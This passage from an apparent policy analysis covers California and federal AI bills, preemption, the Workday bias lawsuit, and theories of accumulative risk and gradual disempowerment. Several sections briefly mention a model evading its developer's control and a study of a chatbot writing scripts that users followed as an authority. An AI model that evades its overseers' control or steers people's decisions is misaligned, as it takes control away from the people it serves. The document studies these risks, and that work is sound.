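Newsom also justified his veto by saying that forthcoming rules from California's privacy agency already "partially covered" some of these uses, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025). A defender of SB 53 can leave automated dismissal to employment law, but Newsom rejected an employment bill partly because privacy rules would deal with the problem. The privacy rules don't apply to automated decisions until January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan warns in *A view from DC* (2026) that many automated systems may fall outside them, because California's privacy law covers only certain businesses.

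AB 1018 was closer to Colorado's original law. CalMatters (2025) reports that businesses and public agencies would have had to tell people when an automated system helped make an important decision about them, such as whether they got a lease, a school place or a job. The bill would also have required testing for bias. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* lists the bill's sponsors as TechEquity Action and SEIU California, a union that also supported SB 53. The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16, and two Senate committees approved it.

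The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then postponed it until 2026. She wanted more time to talk to the governor's office and to opponents, of whom CalMatters counted more than 70. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), she described the pause as a commitment to "getting this critical legislation right".

SB 243 became law on the day Newsom vetoed SB 7. It covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have procedures to prevent harmful content such as encouragement of suicide. Newsom said the state had seen "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech" (CalMatters, 2025).

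California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could show that they were "not foreseeably capable" of harm. In his veto message, quoted in F3 Law's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* (2025), he warned that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. TechNet, an industry group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked him for the veto, according to Tech Policy Press.

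SB 243 covers some harm that SB 53's single-incident rule excludes. If a companion chatbot encourages suicide in sixty separate conversations, its operator may have broken the law in each one, and nobody has to prove that the conversations were a single incident. SB 243 followed within weeks of SB 53 and, for this harm, supports the argument that other laws can cover what SB 53 leaves out.

### What changed in 2026

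On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, a revised version of SB 7. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the first state ban on relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, tell the worker afterwards, and describe the data it used if the worker asks. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the business group CalChamber led the opposition, again complaining that the definitions were too broad.

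Newsom had political reasons to be more receptive this time. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that union leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of them. In an interview for Merchant (2026), *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new laws a breakthrough and said employers had previously had "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. This slightly overstates the gap, because discrimination law already applied to them, but it is hard to reconcile with any argument from 2025 that existing employment law adequately addressed these harms.

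Two other new laws put duties on the companies that supply AI. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists SB 503 among the new protections. The law requires developers of AI tools that help doctors make decisions to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce foreseeable bias. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, strengthens SB 243 by requiring chatbot operators to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. Legislators had removed independent audits from SB 53 a year earlier, so California requires them for companion chatbots used by children but not for a frontier model's ability to help build weapons.

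AB 1018 did worse and appears to have died in the Senate. It returned in August 2026 in a much weaker form, described in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) by OCBC, an Orange County business group. The amendments removed the impact assessments and outside audits, and limited many of the employer's duties to decisions that went against the person. OCBC still opposed the bill as another layer of compliance on top of existing privacy, employment and consumer rules. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* shows the bill awaiting a final Senate vote on August 30, the day before the session closed, and records no vote.

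SB 947's ban protects workers from automated discipline and dismissal. AB 1018 would also have covered hiring, so the difference between the bills matters most for people looking for work.

### What existing discrimination law covers

Rejected applicants can still use older laws, none of which has an exception for software. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with disabilities. Similar federal laws apply to housing and credit, and lenders must give specific reasons for refusing a loan.

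Consumer law can also help. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission obtained a five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition. The pharmacy chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and false matches were more likely in communities where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

American law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is deliberate. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another without a good enough justification. Biased software usually falls under the second kind, since it can pick up a pattern from old hiring data without anybody intending it.

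Suppose a screening tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The women's success rate is two-thirds of the men's, and under federal guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign. In a Title VII case, the women would first have to identify the practice that caused the difference. The employer could then defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeded, the women could still win by showing that the employer had refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

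Each step requires evidence that applicants rarely have. The employer or vendor holds the success rates, and a woman who receives one rejection cannot calculate them.

Title VII lets plaintiffs challenge a whole decision process if they can't separate its parts, so opaque models cause less trouble at the first step of a claim than at later ones. An employer may be unable to explain why a high score predicts good work, which weakens its defense, but the applicants may need access to the model to show that a fairer version would have worked equally well. The impact assessments that Colorado repealed and that were dropped from AB 1018 could have supplied some of this evidence.

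### Mobley v. Workday

One long-running lawsuit tests both disparate impact and the division of responsibility between developers and employers. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a business software company, and never received an offer (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

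Employment law mainly regulates employers, so Mobley had to explain why it should apply to a software vendor. In July 2024 the federal court in Northern California dismissed his intentional discrimination claim but allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of advancing and rejecting applicants.

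In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, in which people with similar claims can join one case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal bar at this stage is low. The court saw a possible "unified policy" in the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Applicants aged 40 and over had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to a notice republished by KCCR. A collective action suits a diffuse harm quite well because it combines many claims that would be too small or too hard to prove alone. The case could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

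In January 2026, HR Dive reports, Workday challenged the age claim by arguing that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. If that view prevailed nationally, older employees could still challenge unintended bias under the act, but the older applicants whom hiring software screens could not.

In June 2026, more than three years after Mobley sued, the court had still not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not cover its screening of out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. Lin let the claims under that law proceed, saying the company could be liable for what happened at its California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

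### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley's case in 2024. But in an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. That September the EEOC's leaders instructed staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

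None of this repealed Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so workers can still bring these claims themselves, as Mobley's lawyers were still doing in 2026. But a private plaintiff has to find a lawyer and pay for statistical experts, while the EEOC can investigate an employer and demand its records. Losing a public investigator is worse for people harmed by software than for most other workers, because people harmed by software are less likely to know they have a claim.

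The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. If it succeeded, state protections could shrink along with federal ones.

### Should the duty fall on the employer or the developer?

There is a good case for giving the main duties to the employer. The same general model can write poems or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which it is doing. The employer chooses the task, sees who gets hired and can put a person in charge of the decision. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that the bill did not account for whether a system was involved in critical decisions. Discrimination law also lets one person bring a claim over one lost job. SB 53 would not let that person bring a claim even if its definition of catastrophic risk included bias, because its duties mostly concern published plans and reports to the state.

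But thousands of employers may use the same model, and few of them can test it properly. The developer could test it once for all of them. *Mobley* only partly closes this gap. A hiring software company can be an employer's agent because it screens applicants on the employer's behalf. If that company builds its tool on another firm's frontier model, the model's developer has not taken over any part of the hiring process, so the agency theory would probably not cover it. SB 503 directly requires some developers to look for bias, but only in tools for medical decisions.

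The failures in Colorado and California undermine the assumption that a harm left out of one law will be covered by another. The separate bills met much the same objections as broad frontier laws: vague terms, excessive scope and the cost of compliance. Newsom signed SB 53 after rejecting SB 1047, chose SB 243 over AB 1064, and accepted SB 947 only after vetoing SB 7. These failures don't prove that discrimination belonged in SB 53. The same business groups would have fought it there, and a bill that contained it might have failed, leaving the state with neither law.

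How well the other route works seems to depend on who is harmed. Children hurt by chatbots have parents who can testify, and children now have stronger protection than SB 53 could have given them. Workers facing automated dismissal had unions whose support a governor with presidential hopes wanted. Rejected job applicants had less leverage, although a large union sponsored their bill. They are hard to organize because most of them don't know that software turned them down, let alone that it turned down others like them. Their losses are spread across many people, which keeps those losses out of the catastrophic definitions and also makes it harder for the applicants to win a law of their own.

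## The 2026 federal proposals and their limits on state law

The argument that other laws can deal with harms outside a catastrophic definition depends on states being free to pass those laws. Congress can take that freedom away through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2026, Anthropic and two members of the House of Representatives each drafted federal bills that combined a narrow definition of catastrophic risk with some degree of preemption.

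### How scope and preemption interact

A federal law could require developers to assess their models only for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If it displaced only state laws on those dangers, a state could still order developers to test their models for bias. If it displaced every state law on how companies build AI, the state would lose that power, and developers would have no specific duty to look for bias under federal or state law.

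| | Narrow preemption | Broad preemption |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow definition** | Federal duties cover catastrophes, and states can regulate other harms | Federal duties cover catastrophes, and other harms may have no rule at all |
| **Broad definition** | Federal duties cover many harms, and states can add to most of them | Federal duties cover many harms, and states can't go further |

The bottom row is hypothetical for now, since CSIS found that every American bill it compared used high thresholds of deaths or economic damage.

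An even more extreme option is to preempt state laws without creating any federal duties. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That December, supporters of preemption tried to add it to a defense bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that this attempt also appeared to have failed.

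If preemption covers exactly the harms in the federal definition, adding a harm to the definition also stops states from regulating it. A federal law that added discrimination but imposed only weak duties could override stronger state laws. Critics who think the definition is too narrow may therefore have good reason not to push for a broader one until Congress is willing to impose strong duties.

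### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which runs 269 pages (Roll Call, 2026). Its rules for frontier developers are similar to those in California's SB 53, including published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it adds audits by federally licensed organizations.

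The draft's definition of catastrophic risk covers deaths, serious injuries and major property damage. Unlike the state laws, it has no single-incident rule, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Without that rule, if an AI agent stole $20 from each of 100 million savers, the thefts could count together as one large loss. Lost wages and rejected job applications would probably still not count, as under SB 53.

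The draft deals with job loss in a separate part. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff and estimate the share of the losses it caused. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also lists provisions for employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and a study of aid for displaced workers.

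The preemption clause is much broader than the definition. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The clause covers small models as well as frontier models, and every kind of harm. It exempts laws that apply to everyone, claims under common law (law developed through judges' decisions), and rules on what happens once a model is in use.

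In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI examines which state laws the draft would displace. He notes that it defines "development" to include training a model, fine-tuning it and evaluating it before release. He expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its label. As precedent, he cites a Supreme Court case that struck down California's ban on selling certain meat. Federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban did so in practice.

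On this reading, the draft would almost certainly displace the three state frontier laws. It would also displace a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bullock is unsure about state laws on chatbots and children, because a company might have to retrain its model to comply with some of them. He also includes Colorado's replacement AI law, although its duties to notify people and review decisions look more like rules on use, which the draft would not displace.

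The distinction between development and use affects what a state could do about the hypothetical model that wrongly rejects a million job applicants. The state could still require employers to have a person review each rejection. It probably could not require the developer to test the model for bias before releasing it, because that is a pre-deployment evaluation.

Readers disagreed about the clause's effect. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to most affect laws such as Illinois's SB 315, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that SB 315 would survive. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said that it preserved states' and parents' ability to protect children, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's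 office. That may have been the intention, but Bullock's doubts about the chatbot laws suggest that the text did not guarantee it.

Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union jointly gave the bill a "hard no". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection. NetChoice, an industry group, objected to the audits.

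Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He worried most that it would block stronger laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He proposed one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would displace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risk only if it enacted robust federal rules on the same subjects. He predicted that this would win over most AI safety advocates, and perhaps child safety groups too.

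### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction in July, when they turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which drops the provisions on jobs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores the single-incident rule and otherwise follows California's definition closely, including its thresholds. It broadens that definition by covering a model that helps someone develop or release a "cyber weapon", so a cyberattack could count even if a human hacker was in charge throughout.

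The bill's preemption clause is much narrower than the June draft's. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the clause as matched to the functions the federal law takes over, and names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as its targets. States could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they handle it, or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and apply general laws on subjects such as civil rights.

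The table gives the likely effect of both texts on six kinds of state rule.

| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers publish safety plans | Blocks it for three years | Blocks it with no end date |
| Developers publish summaries of training data | Blocks it | Probably spares it |
| Developers test for bias before release | Probably blocks it | Probably spares it |
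| Employers review automated rejections | Probably spares it | Spares it |
| Chatbots have safeguards for children | Unclear | Spares it |
| Developers report deaths among adult chatbot users | Probably spares it | May block it |

The last row shows that a gap can arise even when the sponsors try to match preemption to the federal duties. The transparency clause applies only to catastrophic risks, but the incident reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum size. If the sixty people in the California chatbot example were adults, a state law requiring the developer to report their deaths might be blocked, even though the federal bill would not require a report. The state could perhaps avoid this by putting the duty on companies that only operate chatbots, but many developers operate their own. Adding a few words to limit the reporting clause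 to catastrophic risks would fix the problem.

The bill is also unclear about whether it covers existing state laws. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that duties already in force are not new, though the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise.

The narrow definition also affects how auditors judge whether the largest developers have done enough, because the bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not define benefits, so they could include savings from replacing staff, while the staff's lost pay would not count as a catastrophic cost. For example, a model might save employers $60 billion, including $55 billion in wages they no longer pay, and have expected catastrophic losses of $10 billion. The model would pass if all the savings counted as benefits, but it would fail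 if the auditor subtracted the lost wages, because the net benefit would then be only $5 billion.

The bill lets a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that decide which companies it covers, but not change the list of dangers in its definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned about this kind of rigidity when it argued against making SB 53 the national standard. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend its law fairly easily, while Congress can take years to change a law even when most people agree on the change.

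### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

The four catastrophic risks in Anthropic's June 2026 framework do not include job loss or discrimination. The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses. It would cover companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development.

Anthropic argued that preemption should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate child safety, consumer protection and everything else outside the federal law's specific safety functions. It also argued that Congress should not displace any state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. This version of narrow scope does the least damage to other laws, and it answers the most serious objection to the Great American AI Act draft.

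On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which uses California's thresholds and single-incident rule. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) lists the qualifying causes as biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model that evades its developer's control.

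Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a dangerous model only through the courts. An independent evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. According to Novara Media, officials would also have to show that the danger was imminent and that nothing else could prevent it.

Novara Media reports that the October draft would stop states from enforcing tougher safety laws. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the June framework, which would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. If the draft follows that principle, it would do little damage to state laws on harms outside its definition. It is less clear how the draft meets Anthropic's other condition, that the government have power to block or deter dangerous releases beyond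 what existing law and the proposals then before Congress provided. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

The draft would also bar other federal departments and agencies from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, TechSpot reports. Anthropic recently experienced such an intervention. Bullock writes that on June 12 the administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from public use.

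A rule like this can limit federal agencies in the same way that preemption limits states. If only a catastrophic risk can justify suspending a model, and the definition leaves out discrimination and deception, a civil rights or consumer agency could not have a model withdrawn over those harms. The FRONTIER Act avoids this, because its similar clause applies only to actions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company's draft would not stop the government from using its other tools, a statement that is hard to reconcile with TechSpot's description.

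### Complaints about the bar and complaints about the list

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Zvi Mowshowitz called the conditions for federal intervention an "absurdly high bar" and said the bill would leave people less safe than if legislators did nothing. Novara Media also cites Nathan Calvin, Nat Purser and Nate Soares, who warned that the bill would weaken existing safeguards and limit federal oversight. Gold (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that a company long seen as promoting safety was now on the defensive.

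Cimino replied that the wording on thresholds came directly from California law, but acknowledged it might be "time to re-evaluate thresholds" to make the national standard as strong as possible. Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

The copy of California's statute on CounselStack confirms that Cimino was right about the source of the definition. But in California the definition mostly determines what a developer must study, publish and report, while in Anthropic's draft it also determines when the government may stop a model. A high threshold may be reasonable for a duty to write a safety plan, since it keeps the paperwork manageable. It is much harder to defend as a minimum for intervention, because officials who expected a model to kill 40 people would need another power to stop it.

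These complaints are that the bar is too high. Anthropic could answer many of them by lowering its thresholds to five deaths and $100 million and letting Commerce act without a judge. But a lower bar would not help clerks who lose their jobs or applicants whom a biased model rejects.

The complaints about which harms matter came mainly in June, and most were about preemption. Haworth wanted states to keep their civil rights and consumer protection laws, but she did not ask Congress to define discrimination as a catastrophe. The union leaders objected that the bill blocked responsible state laws at workers' expense. Many critics may therefore accept a narrow federal definition if the preemption is just as narrow.

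### November and December 2026

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would let the government act earlier than it could with a court order against a model's release. These proposals respond to the criticism that Anthropic's October draft was weak, but they would not bring job loss or discrimination under federal frontier rules.

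The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. TechSpot, apparently describing the same pact under another name, notes that it depends largely on companies policing themselves. According to a December 2026 Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A voluntary accord cannot displace state law, but it also gives rejected job applicants no new rights.

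Bills in Congress have continued to treat different harms separately. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to TechSpot. The Future of Privacy Forum had counted five major federal proposals on chatbots by June, and Senators Wyden and Kelly have their own bills to help workers.

### Did narrow scope produce agreement in Congress?

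LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, including Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan, who had favored more oversight of AI. Six representatives with such different starting points have accepted nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, New York and Illinois, which supports the consensus argument.

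But agreement on the list of dangers has not been enough to pass a law. LegiScan shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported in June that many observers doubted the earlier draft would get out of committee. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold.

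Most of the recorded objections concern preemption, the burden on companies or the strength of federal powers, and would remain even if everyone accepted the same short list of harms. Preemption may have lost the bill some of the support that its narrow definition had won, since it turned child safety groups and unions against a bill about catastrophes. As in the states, nobody has offered Congress a frontier bill with a broad definition and light duties, so it is unclear whether its members would reject one.

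Until Congress acts, the states keep their authority over both kinds of harm.

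## Proposals to count slow harms as catastrophic

Federal and state lawmakers have mostly treated catastrophes and diffuse harms as separate problems that need separate bills. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this division is a mistake, because slow harms can end in catastrophe. If they are right, the current definitions of catastrophic risk are too narrow even for people who care only about catastrophes.

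### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. In the decisive version, the damage comes from one abrupt event. The standard example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that pursues a badly chosen goal and seizes whatever resources it needs. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event". Legislators who write rules that count only harm from a single incident define catastrophe in much the same way.

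In the accumulative version, no single AI system has to be dangerous enough to end civilization. Kasirzadeh's account has roughly four steps:

1. Many AI systems cause local disruptions, such as layoffs in one industry or a flood of fake news before an election.
2. The disruptions spread through the connections between economic, political and military systems. Workers who lose their jobs, for example, may also lose trust in a government that did not help them.
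3. The disruptions reinforce one another. A government that expands surveillance meets resistance, and responds with more surveillance.
4. Society becomes less able to correct its mistakes, until a shock that it would once have survived sets off failures in one system after another.

Climate change is her comparison. Each emission seems minor, but together they may do irreversible damage.

She illustrates the process with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity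 on three continents. Financial markets, which AI has already destabilized, crash, and riots follow. Years of divisive propaganda hamper efforts to restore order. Governments dealing with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Current laws such as SB 53 already cover the trigger in this scenario, a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, so a defender of SB 53 could argue that the way to prevent the collapse is to prevent the attack. But in a society this weak, many other shocks could have the same effect, including earthquakes and bank failures that no AI law can prevent.

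A hypothetical calculation shows how such a danger could grow. Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of a severe shock each year. In the first year, one shock in a hundred would cause a collapse, so the chance of a collapse that year is 0.1 percent. AI then gradually weakens the country's institutions, and the share of shocks that would cause a collapse rises by one percentage point a year. By year 30 the share is 30 percent, and the chance of a collapse that year is 3 percent. The chance of getting through all 30 years without a collapse is (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.002) × … × (1 − 0.030), or about 62.5 percent.

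| Year | Chance of collapse in that year | Chance of collapse by the end of that year | The same, if institutions never weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 19.1% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% |

If the law required action only when the chance of collapse in a single year passed 5 percent, it would never apply. Measuring the harm from each year's new AI products wouldn't help either, because it is always a tenth of a percentage point. Yet the country has a better than one in three chance of collapsing within 30 years. The numbers are arbitrary, and the result depends on nobody repairing the damage.

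This kind of danger may also be hard to see. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a nuclear war or an outbreak gives people a concrete event to discuss, even when they can't estimate its likelihood. Detecting an accumulative risk requires studying a long sequence of uses, including what people repeat, what they leave out, and how earlier decisions change later ones. For example, if many officials rely on similar AI recommendations, they may strengthen the same bias across thousands of cases. An incident report would miss most of this because it describes only one event.

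### Gradual disempowerment

A slow catastrophe might not involve a collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society, a process they call "gradual disempowerment", even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

Their argument starts from the ways people keep large institutions working for them. Some of these are deliberate, such as voting and choosing what to buy. People also have influence because institutions need them. A company needs workers, an army needs soldiers and a government needs taxpayers, so each has to offer them something in return. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

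AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, politics and culture. If AI replaces workers and takes over business decisions, people who earn less would also spend less, so companies would have less reason to make what those people want. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI for administration and security would depend less on its citizens' cooperation. AI could also produce more of the news, art and conversation from which people get their values, and the ideas that spread may be bad for the people who adopt them.

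Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People who lose influence in one area can now often use their influence in another to win it back. Badly paid workers can vote for higher taxes on profits, and citizens of an oppressive state can go on strike. But a strike has little force if employers don't need the strikers, and a vote may count for less if AI companies supply most of the government's money and much of what voters read.

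*Position* (2026), a paper by other researchers, compares this future with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources. Such governments have less incentive to look after people whose work they don't need. The paper therefore proposes taxing AI use by the token (the unit of text a model processes), and recommends passing the tax before AI removes that incentive elsewhere. The comparison is only partly convincing. The paper is wrong to include Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, since both governments spend heavily on their citizens. But neither lets citizens vote its rulers out, so the two countries illustrate a loss of influence better than a loss of income. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has stayed one.

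SB 53's definition includes loss of control, but only where a model evades the control of its developer or user. It would not cover gradual disempowerment, in which humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' instructions. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes this possibility in its introduction to an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors.

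Permanent disempowerment means that people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI does not by itself make people powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. A ministry that lets AI decide benefit claims still has control if its officials can overrule or replace the system. It would be closer to losing control if it had dismissed everyone who knew how to decide a claim.

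By late 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through reports such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. A related concern appears in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, where the company's leaders give human control as a reason to limit superintelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles, that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes, who writes about learning technology, reads this as a fancy way of setting no limits. Even a strict capability limit would address only part of the problem, because people could still hand over most of their decisions to models that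 stay below it.

### Models and evidence from 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer work is theoretical. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) estimates how much income the owner of an AI model could collect by charging a markup on its use. In the baseline case, that income settles at about an eighth of the economy's output. It reaches about a quarter if the owner can raise the markup as companies come to depend on the model, and nearly half if AI-run businesses also take over a growing share of the economy. The wide range suggests that the result depends heavily on competition, which is the simulation's weakest point because it does not model AI-run firms competing with firms that employ people.

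*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which people maintain their capacity to adapt to change by exploring for themselves, and explore less when AI does it for them. In the model, a sufficiently capable group can keep its capacity indefinitely if AI assistance stays below a critical level, but above that level its capacity falls toward zero. A group can also lose its capacity at a lower level of assistance if that capacity has already dropped below a certain minimum. A steady increase in assistance can therefore cause a collapse that nobody would predict from the early years.

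The model also implies that current performance is a poor measure of resilience, because AI can keep results high while people's own abilities decline. The model doesn't show that whole societies behave this way, but its first step fits the results of the Turkish students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and then did worse on an exam without it.

The most direct evidence of disempowerment concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, found cases of the chatbot writing complete scripts for personal decisions that involved people's values. Users appeared to follow these scripts word for word, and some treated Claude as an authority figure. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower someone became more common over time, though the researchers could not establish why. They studied individuals partly because it was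 feasible. Their findings about personal decisions fall far short of showing that governments have stopped needing their citizens, and American employment data do not yet suggest that the economy has stopped needing workers.

*Expert Assessment* (2025) extends the reasoning to the environment. If farms and distributors all relied on AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics, one failure could spread quickly through the food supply. The AI industry's use of water and land could also leave natural systems less able to absorb such a shock.

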